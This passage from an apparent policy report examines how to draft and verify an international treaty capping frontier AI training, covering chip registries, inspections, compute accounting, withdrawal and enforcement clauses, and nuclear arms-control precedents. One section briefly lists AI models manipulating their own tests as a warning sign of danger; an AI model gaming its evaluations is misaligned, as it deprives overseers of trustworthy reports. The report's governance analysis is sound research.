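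However, millions of AI chips are already in use, and the two researchers knew of no central record of them. A draft should therefore set a date for owners to declare their chips and require chipmakers to hand over their sales records, so that inspectors can compare the two. Suppose chipmakers had sold 500,000 chips in a country and owners there declared 470,000. Some of the missing 30,000 would have broken or gone abroad. But at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 30,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 hours, so an error of six per cent would be far too large.

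Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared data centres. If a chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 50,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide from anyone studying the grid. A thousand chips draw 1.4 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do, and 16 chips, the threshold for regulation in MIRI's draft, draw about 22 kilowatts. Scher and Thiergart think looking for buildings may work if the agreement covers only sites with more than about 50,000 chips. If it also covers smaller sites, they would track the chips instead. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

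A clause on satellites is easy to include because governments will watch each other anyway. Arms-control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 authorised "national technical means", such as satellites, and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. A drafter can copy that language to protect the observation of data centres, though satellites cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a model or to answer users' questions.

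### Inspectors at declared sites

Inspectors could start work as soon as governments let them in. In Scher and Thiergart's scheme, a country declares its AI data centres, and inspectors visit to count the chips and check a random sample against the registry. Cameras and perimeter controls then show whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart also suggest moving chips into fewer buildings, much as MIRI's draft does.

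A sample can be quite small. If a fraction f of the declared chips is missing and inspectors check n places at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is approximately:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one per cent of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of noticing; if five per cent are missing, a sample of 60 is enough. A drafter can therefore set the sample size by deciding how small a loss inspectors must be able to detect. The text should also set how often inspectors may visit. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 only the number of inspections separated the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests.

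Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, so Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting". The operator logs the work each chip has done, and inspectors verify parts of the log, for instance by rerunning a declared job and comparing the results. Inspectors can leave some entries unconfirmed as long as they show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

How much they must confirm depends heavily on the cap. The figures below assume the same speed per chip as before and a hypothetical site with 20,000 chips, or about 175 million chip-hours a year.

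| Cap | Chip-hours needed to reach it | Share of the site's year | Share inspectors must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 4% | 96% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 40% | 60% |

So a strict cap is much harder to verify at a large data centre than a loose one. An inspector who could explain 90 per cent of a site's work would have more than enough information to verify a cap of 10^26, but not enough to verify MIRI's. The table's figures are for a single site. If several sites could share a run, inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

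Rerunning jobs is also difficult because the operator's code and data may be secret. The two countries would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

For uncovering secret projects at unregistered sites, Scher (2026) ranks whistleblowers first and ordinary intelligence work second. He would pay informants and offer asylum to them and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

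Offers of money and asylum might not be enough to persuade whistleblowers in a country that jails people for speaking to foreigners. A secret military project would also pick its staff for loyalty. Whistleblowing probably works best against companies, whose employees have friends at rival firms and fewer reasons to keep quiet about a crime.

Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a facility's staff. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could attend to prevent misconduct. That would reassure that government, but the researcher might say less. Scher also lists lie detectors, though he accepts that their reliability is unproven.

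The same convention allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. No state has ever used this right. Governments may have thought the accusation would do them too much harm, or feared an inspection in return. A draft AI agreement could make such inspections less confrontational by requiring inspectors to make a small, fixed number of short-notice visits to every party each year.

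### Devices on chips and networks

Baker and colleagues' six layers are security features built into AI chips, two kinds of monitoring equipment attached to them, and three methods that rely on people. They propose this many so that some layers can catch what others miss. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, only one violation in 64 would escape all six. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a security service good at silencing staff would weaken all three human layers at once. Much of the equipment still has to be built and tested against serious attack, so a treaty signed now would have to rely mainly on the human layers.

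#### Location

Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places helps to verify where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and the check is worthless if someone can extract the key and use it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a capable state. They expected secure new chips to take at least two years to develop, and more than a year after that to replace most chips in use.

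A quicker option is to add a small secure processor to each existing chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and making and installing the devices another year. The processor could later do more, such as comparing the chip's memory with the job its owner has declared. But technicians would need access to every chip, and each government would need to be sure that the other had not built in a back door.

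#### Activity

Another method restricts the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange adjustments to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. A link of one gigabit per second would need almost four and a half hours to carry it, and training takes many thousands of these exchanges. A written answer of 1,000 tokens is a few kilobytes and would cross the same link almost instantly. Inspectors could therefore allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The chips could still be used to answer questions, but would be very inefficient for a large training run.

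Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors never have to see the operator's code. Its main weakness is that better methods of distributed training need less communication, so a technical body would have to review the permitted speed regularly. They are less confident about inferring a chip's activity from its power use, at least when a state is trying to mislead the observer.

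#### Readiness

Scher and Thiergart allowed two years for secure chips, and more than that has passed since their paper. Yet in June 2026 Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that needed significant research. Such estimates are better read as the time needed once someone funds the work. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, expects an AI disaster to lead President Trump to ask for proof that China has stopped. He told Shapira in the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm this with confidence does not exist today.

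That is a good reason to start early, even for people who aren't convinced a limit is necessary. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt whether the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the drawbacks, but they still want the United States to speed up work on verification. A drafter could apply the same idea by having the treaty start with a registry and inspectors, and add devices once an agreed test shows they work.

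### Checking a research ban

Research is much harder to observe than training. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the new methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters. But some ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI will eventually need more chips.

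Scher's 28 mechanisms cover four targets: secret projects, known laboratories, declared chips, and the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. He favours automated review for known laboratories, in which an AI system would read all their code and report to inspectors only when something looked like forbidden research, without revealing the rest. The system would have to be hard to fool, and inspectors would have to know that it had seen all the code. Scher would also place full-time auditors in some laboratories, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978.

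His most useful suggestion may be to examine the training methods used on declared chips. A secret group might discover something on a few machines, but it would probably want a large data centre to exploit the discovery, and most of those would be under observation. If inspectors allowed only methods that were already known or had no bearing on frontier AI, the group could not use its discovery there. Its research would then be less valuable, although the check would not reveal it.

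Automated research would undermine much of this. Scher puts the number of people who matter to frontier research in the tens of thousands, few enough to watch. AI systems that could do the same work would be easy to copy and much harder to detect. A hidden project would then need only chips, not experts who might reveal it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and it would be worse if such systems existed before the ban began. However, few people would object to intensive surveillance of software.

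Criminal penalties may limit prohibited research as much as inspections do. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between one and ten per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. He also warns that governments could use some of the 28 mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He gives no development times or costs for any of them, so a government would need separate estimates before it could budget for them.

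### Why inspection can make an agreement impossible

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for everyone, because an agreement needs inspection, and inspection reveals more than whether a state is complying. It may also show a rival where the weapons are or how to defeat them. An agreement is possible only if each side can safely allow enough inspection to reassure the other. Often one side can't, so both keep arming even though they would prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

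On AI data centres, the result depends on which rule the inspectors have to check:

| Rule | What inspectors need | What the host exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A declared number of chips | Entry to the building and a sample of serial numbers | The site's location and size |
| A compute cap | Records of all large jobs, some of them rerun | How the site is used, and perhaps some code |
| A limit on a model's abilities | A way to test the real model | The model's weaknesses |
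| A research ban | Code, plans and access to staff | The company's best methods |

Chip counts look manageable to verify, since commercial analysts already publish estimates for the largest sites. MIRI's cap looks much harder, because developers would have to hand over the code and data for every monitored run. An American company would in effect show its methods to its main foreign competitor, and the US government would worry about exposing military work in the same building. Fears for company secrets also hampered the failed attempt to write a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

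*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. If observers can't easily distinguish the two uses, they need more intrusive inspection. If the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, the same inspection exposes more. Agreements are hardest to reach where both are true, which Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone".

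AI data centres seem to be in that zone. The same chips can serve a bank and an army on the same day, and they look the same from outside. But a compute cap only has to separate large training runs from other computing, which is easier than separating military from civilian use, particularly if most chips have slow connections or can only run existing models. Moving permitted training to a few dedicated sites would also keep inspectors away from the data centres that hospitals, banks and ministries use. A drafter can therefore make a limit easier to verify through rules on equipment and buildings, as well as through inspectors' powers.

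A device that could confirm compliance without revealing anything else might also ease the trade-off directly. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends investing in such methods. Each state would still have to trust the device. That would be easier if engineers from both countries designed it together and either country could take samples apart.

RAND's researchers add that openness may hurt one rival more than the other, and that whether restraint is possible depends on the rival it would hurt more. The United States probably has more to lose from exposing its companies' methods. China may be more reluctant to reveal how many chips it has, or to let foreigners question its scientists. RAND suggests helping the rival build its own system of oversight. A state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove anything to others, so a national chip registry and company audits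 would be useful preparation even without a treaty.

### Whether a pact can work without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) thinks the two countries could reach an agreement despite lasting distrust. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. In her view, governments should agree on warning signs of a catastrophe and on which work would slow or stop when those signs appear. The signs she suggests include rapid growth in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in chip use. Since perfect verification is impossible, she would settle for making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

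A simple calculation shows what "enough" means. Let G be a state's gain if it cheats unnoticed, L its loss if others catch it, and p the chance of that. Cheating pays on average if (1 − p) × G is more than p × L. To deter it, the parties need:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a detection rate just over 50 per cent is enough. If the gain is four times the loss, the rate has to exceed 80 per cent, and if it is nineteen times the loss, 95 per cent. Wagman is therefore right that verification can be imperfect. But many people believe the first country to build superintelligence would gain an enormous advantage, and for a government that believes this, the required rate is close to 100 per cent.

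In RAND's model of two rivals, verification deters cheating less as they come to believe that human-level AI is near, because little time remains to punish it. In the formula, L shrinks and the required p rises. A state that expects to suffer from a catastrophe it helps to cause has less to gain by cheating, but RAND finds that this fear doesn't deter a state that mainly wants to reach human-level AI first.

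Checking for Wagman's warning signs may also require more openness than checking a compute cap. Inspectors could observe an increase in chip use from outside the laboratory, but they would need the company's internal records to learn how much research AI systems are doing or whether a model is manipulating its tests. She notes that placing evaluators inside companies doesn't settle how the United States and China would check on each other.

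Her model for this is the FATF. She wrote in Fortune (2026) that its system combined common standards with expert review and real consequences for countries that fell short, and that it changed behaviour without decades of treaty ratification. The comparison is helpful for company rules such as incident reports but weaker for a secret state project. A bank transfer usually leaves records at two institutions, so investigators who can't see one set may see the other, whereas a training run has no second party to keep a record.

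Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further than Wagman by arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. That is true if both governments would rather hold back together than win alone, perhaps because they think even the winner would lose control of the AI. Each would then need only reassurance that the other was holding back. If one of them would rather win alone, restraint is rational for it only while the other is likely to catch it cheating, so the argument depends on the same p as Wagman's.

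In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Auditors can check compliance with rules about process without having to measure AI ability. It is easier to establish whether a company assessed the risks before a training run than whether its model is dangerous. Few auditors could yet do this for rival governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and the auditing profession would have to grow considerably to provide the higher ones. Martin and Kelly's approach would suit declared laboratories, but audits cover only the companies and projects that auditors know about, so a treaty between rivals would also need chip records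 and intelligence work to look for undeclared ones.

### A checklist for judging a verification clause

- **Scope:** Does the clause cover the location of chips, their use and, if the draft bans any research, that research too?
- **Starting count:** By what date must owners declare their chips, and which independent records will inspectors compare with the declarations?
- **Permitted error:** How many missing chips or unexplained chip-hours count as a violation, and how long would a forbidden run take within that margin?
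- **Readiness:** Could inspectors start with methods that exist today? If the clause relies on new devices, who pays for them, who tests them, and which rules apply until they work?
- **Undeclared sites:** What gives the parties a chance of finding a data centre that nobody has reported?
- **Access:** How many visits may inspectors make each year, at what notice, and can the host refuse?
- **Exposure:** What would a rival learn from an inspection besides whether the host is complying, and could inspectors manage with less?
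- **Equal burden:** Which party gives up more secrets, and does the draft offer it anything in return?
- **Witnesses:** Can staff report a violation safely, including to someone outside their own country?
- **Abuse:** Who prevents a government from using the inspections against critics or harmless research?
- **Speed:** Would the other parties learn of a violation while they still had time to respond?
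- **Revision:** Who updates the methods as training becomes more efficient, and can one party block the update?

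## Writing the terms of entry, exit and enforcement

Inspectors have a right to enter a data centre only while the agreement binds the host country's government. A draft therefore has to specify who must join before the agreement takes effect, how long its limits last, how a party can withdraw, and how the parties will treat countries that never join.

### Who must join before the treaty binds

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how badly an entry-into-force rule can go wrong. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains that it takes effect 180 days after every state listed in its second annex has ratified it. The 44 listed states had nuclear research or power reactors during the negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive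 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The rule was meant to bring in every country that might build a bomb, but it also let each of them block the treaty by not ratifying it.

Thirty years after President Clinton signed it, the treaty is still not in force. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but only 35 from the list of 44. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine that are missing:

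| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Some of these states base their decisions on what others do. Kommersant reports that Russia revoked its ratification to match the United States' position, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has argued that China would probably ratify if the United States did. The states that have ratified can do little except hold conferences. In a 2025 declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states on the list.

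The treaty has still had some effect. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. More than 90 per cent of the treaty's 337 monitoring facilities are running, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that very small tests might therefore go undetected, or that one state might accuse another of cheating, as the United States recently accused China and Russia. A lack of on-site inspections would weaken an AI cap more, because seismometers can pick up most nuclear explosions from far away, but no instrument outside a data centre can reliably show what its chips are computing.

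Drafters have several other rules to choose from:

| Rule | Example | Result or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any two states | Miotti's compute cap | It could take effect without a single frontier developer |
| Any 50 states | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | In force since 2021, without any nuclear-armed state |
| Every state on a long list | Test-ban treaty | Not in force after 30 years |
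| A few named states and a number of others | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: three named states and 40 others | In force within two years |
| A number of states with a share of the problem | Paris Agreement: 55 states with 55 per cent of emissions | In force within a year |

The nuclear prohibition treaty met its low threshold for entry into force, and none of its 101 signatories is violating it, according to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026). But the nuclear powers have been enlarging their arsenals.

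MIRI's draft has no article on entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from that date. Since the United States and China would run the agreement, its drafters presumably expect it to start when both have joined. Requiring a short list of named states to join first seems the best choice for a training cap. Alternatively, the treaty could start once the states that have joined host, say, 90 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Only a state with more than a tenth of the total could then block the cap alone. This rule would need a reliable count of chips before the treaty began. Under either rule, states that had already ratified could let inspectors in provisionally while they waited for the rest.

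### When the limit should end

Before accepting a limit, governments will want to know how long it will last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question for a cap on computing power, assuming that China and the NATO states have signed and that some less capable countries have not. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, defines a point of success at which it would end. Most of their exit clauses deal with a state that wants to leave early.

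Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and judges seven types by four tests. The first is accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real danger even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper. The second is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition. The third is whether a state keeps enough sovereignty to leave if its own assessment changes, and the fourth is whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

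| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
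| Safety and preparedness have improved | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body will set the condition | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some look generous. Years without incidents would show that existing models were fairly safe, but reveal little about the larger models a higher cap would allow. Finke makes this point himself, and adds that someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

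He ranks accuracy first, which favours a condition based on preparedness. But what counts as being prepared depends on why the parties wanted a limit:

- If they fear misuse, they could require a capable model to withstand paid attackers for a set time. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on one defended system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people managed it within five days.
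- If they fear losing control of AI, they could require researchers to explain a model's outputs completely through features that people understand. Nobody has yet agreed on a precise test for this.
- If they fear mass unemployment or international upheaval, each government could have to submit a plan for dealing with it. A government could meet that condition with a worthless plan.
- If they mainly fear a race between companies, they could wait until a joint international project had replaced the competing ones. Any state whose membership was essential could then keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

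States may sign the same cap for different reasons, so they may also disagree about when it has achieved its purpose. Finke proposes imposing the cap first and settling that condition later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

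The weakness of this plan is that the limit ends if governments disagree. A government that wanted to resume training would only have to reject every proposal, and its companies could spend the fifth year preparing. Finke acknowledges that developers might prepare this way under any fixed time limit. The cap would also be less restrictive by then. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run at the cap after five years would match one that used about 240 times as much compute at the start.

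MIRI's draft has the opposite default, with unlimited duration and a cap that stays until the United States and China both agree to change it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the cap, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and strong controls on misuse. But these conditions aren't in the articles, so either country could keep the cap forever, even after researchers had solved alignment. As a compromise, a drafter could have the cap continue after five years unless a stated majority, including both leading powers, voted to raise it. The draft could also require the organisation to publish its conditions for raising the cap by the third year.

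### Withdrawal and breakout

Most arms-control treaties allow a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Because the party makes that judgment itself, the notice period is usually the only practical restraint.

| Agreement | Notice | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice, which ended the treaty |
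| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind, and left in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | None |
| Test-ban treaty (1996) | Six months | Not yet in force |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after an initial three | The United States gave notice twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year, longer during a war | None |

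Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an AI cap, while MIRI's draft requires twelve. He bases his figure on the fastest large AI data centre so far, which took about four months to build. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips for a training run at the limit and began building a site for them, a party that gave notice at that point could leave in time to stay ahead. The shorter period helps a state with good reason to leave, but the remaining states would want as much warning as possible.

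A longer notice period would not necessarily give them more warning. Suppose a party has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and wants to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP:

speed = 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

time = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the party gives four months' notice on 1 January, it must keep to the cap until the end of April. But if it starts a training run above the cap that same day, it will finish on 30 January. It could complete twelve such runs during a twelve-month notice period. A notice period only delays a government that keeps its word, and other governments have less to fear from that kind of government. The first run might produce nothing dramatic, since 10^26 FLOP is roughly the scale of 2026's frontier models, but better training methods would raise the danger every year.

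What protects the other parties is the number of chips that nobody can use quickly. If they want a certain warning time, then:

chips a state may keep ready = size of the run ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × warning time in seconds)

| Warning time | Chips ready for training, for a run of 10^26 FLOP | For a run of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Four months | 24,000 | 240 |
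| One year | 7,900 | 79 |

Any other chips would have to be kept out of use in a way that takes longer than the warning time to reverse. A seal would show inspectors that someone had reactivated a chip, but workers could remove thousands of seals in a few days. Removing the fast connections between chips and storing them elsewhere might add weeks or months, depending on how easily the state could get replacements. Dismantling the machines would take longer to undo, but it would end the services that run on them.

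Joint control would leave the chips in use. Scher and colleagues mention three forms: switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize the equipment. All three could work against a sudden breakout, but they would also give foreign governments power over computers that banks, hospitals and perhaps armies depend on. A state might use a switch in an unrelated crisis, or a hacker might find it. These methods would also need secure hardware that doesn't yet exist.

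The drafters left joint control out of their text. Under their Article XV, a departing state must use its twelve months of notice to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to the agreement's governing council, or destroy them under supervision. They say this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to give up its best computers, so the physical restraints need to be in place from the first day of membership.

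### States that stay outside

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Members have less reason to leave an agreement that is better at restraining outside states.

MIRI's draft first bars non-members from owning or operating AI chips and chip factories that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. For a country that gets around the export bans, Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The same measures apply to a member that cheats and to a state that has withdrawn. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that members don't have to enforce the ban against non-members, but must help with reasonable enforcement measures or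 at least not obstruct them.

The article sets limits on force. An attacker must have credible evidence, act proportionately, and explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, and the council reviews each attack afterwards.

#### The risk of war

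These limits on the use of force may not prevent many attacks. Because the draft treats any unauthorised training run above the cap as an attempt to build superintelligence, a harmless run in a country that had never signed could meet the first condition for an attack. The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary, but the body that judges this decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run is one.

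Threats of force can also encourage what they are meant to prevent. Kommersant links recent attacks on states without nuclear weapons, including American attacks on Iran and Venezuela, to growing interest in nuclear weapons as the only effective protection. A country threatened over AI might likewise put its data centres underground or train its models faster. A threat against the United States or China would hardly be believable, since carrying it out could start a nuclear war.

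Scher and colleagues reply that the danger exists with or without the clause. They think leaders who understood superintelligence would use force to stop it anyway, and that saying so openly makes deterrence clearer. A written rule can also restrain those leaders, for instance by forbidding annexation. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents.

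The argument about restraint is better than the one about deterrence. The drafters admit that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated, and governments would know about the threat anyway. A drafter could keep the restraints on force but remove the permission to use it, by writing that nothing in the agreement authorises force and that any party using it must still meet the listed conditions. Hesitant governments would then have one less reason to refuse to sign.

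#### Entrenching the leaders

An export ban is less attractive to countries that have no frontier company. The United States and China would control the council, their companies would keep the best existing models, and everyone else would have to join on terms set by those two countries or do without AI chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divides nuclear from non-nuclear states, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it.

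The MIRI cap is fairer than that treaty in one respect, because it applies equally to the two leading countries. The drafters accept that it would give up America's technological lead. They would let the council admit more members and suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those offers appear in the commentary, while the ban on chips is in the first article. A government deciding whether to sign would want a guaranteed right to buy chips for permitted uses and a way to appeal if a supplier refused.

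### Starting with smaller steps

Few governments would accept all of this at once. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how the United States and China might reach the full agreement in stages:

1. They issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
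3. They negotiate the cap and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. It puts the solutions into practice.

The drafters call this a hypothetical path and do not recommend it. The notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, advise against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

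Past agreements give mixed evidence on whether early stages lead to later ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mostly committed states to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have voluntarily exchanged information for decades without agreeing on inspections. Even modest steps can stall. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups suggested confidence-building measures at nuclear test sites, but some states dismissed them as premature. In 2023 a senior American official proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe some of each other's experiments, and Kimball was still calling for such measures in September 2026. Existing limits can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according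 to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

Finke doubts that AI can follow the ozone example, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer thinned. His own plan therefore reverses the usual order and has the limits take effect before the parties settle the details. The drawback is that governments must accept the limits, the hardest part, at the start.

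If they won't, a drafter can start with steps that later ones will need, such as a chip registry. A hotline, by contrast, could operate for decades without bringing a cap any closer. The text could also make the next stage automatic. For instance, the cap could begin 18 months after the registry opened, as long as inspectors had accounted for an agreed share of the chips and the two leading powers had not both voted to postpone it. A government that wanted to stop the process would then have to persuade its rival or openly withdraw.

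The deadlines within each stage need the same care. Article V allows 120 days for moving chips into declared facilities, but the expected timeline in MIRI's appendix on finding chips runs to two years, so a party that kept exactly to the appendix would be violating the treaty by day 121. The timeline covers sites with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth, those with more than 100 by the hundredth, and the smallest ones within two years.

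## Getting a draft adopted: what the nuclear cases show

A draft's terms matter only once a government takes it up. Scientists took ideas about nuclear limits to American or Soviet leaders in 1946, 1962, the years before 1972, and 1986. The 1946 attempt failed. Agreements followed the other three, but each was narrower than the scientists had wanted. The scientists' contribution is hard to judge, because leaders usually have their own reasons for signing an agreement.

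### The Acheson-Lilienthal report, 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, who wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Lilienthal, Barnard and colleagues, 1946). Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. Three others were executives at New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. The fifth, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. He taught the others how atomic energy worked and then drafted most of the plan, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a history written for people who work on AI governance.

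The consultants assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a determined government from making bombs. They wanted a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. Governments could run research laboratories and power stations under licence from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would start far ahead if the system broke down.

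The plan had two weak points. Oppenheimer hoped that "denaturing", which means mixing in another isotope of the same element, would make reactor fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical. The consultants also did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs or what would happen to those it already had. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness about existing bombs was probably deliberate, since some Americans wanted to destroy them and others wanted to give them to the UN.

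Getting officials to read the report was easy because they had commissioned it. The trouble began in March, when President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch as American representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, with power to make policy. Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress and conservatives, refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan and chose advisers who knew little about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted the appointment.

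Baruch presented his version on 14 June in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

| Matter | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority owns them | Private firms have a larger role | No international ownership |
| Breaches | Openness gives early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Each country punishes its own violators |
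| Security Council veto | No change proposed | No veto over punishment | Veto stays |
| American bombs | Handed over last | Disposed of once the whole system works | Destroyed within three months |

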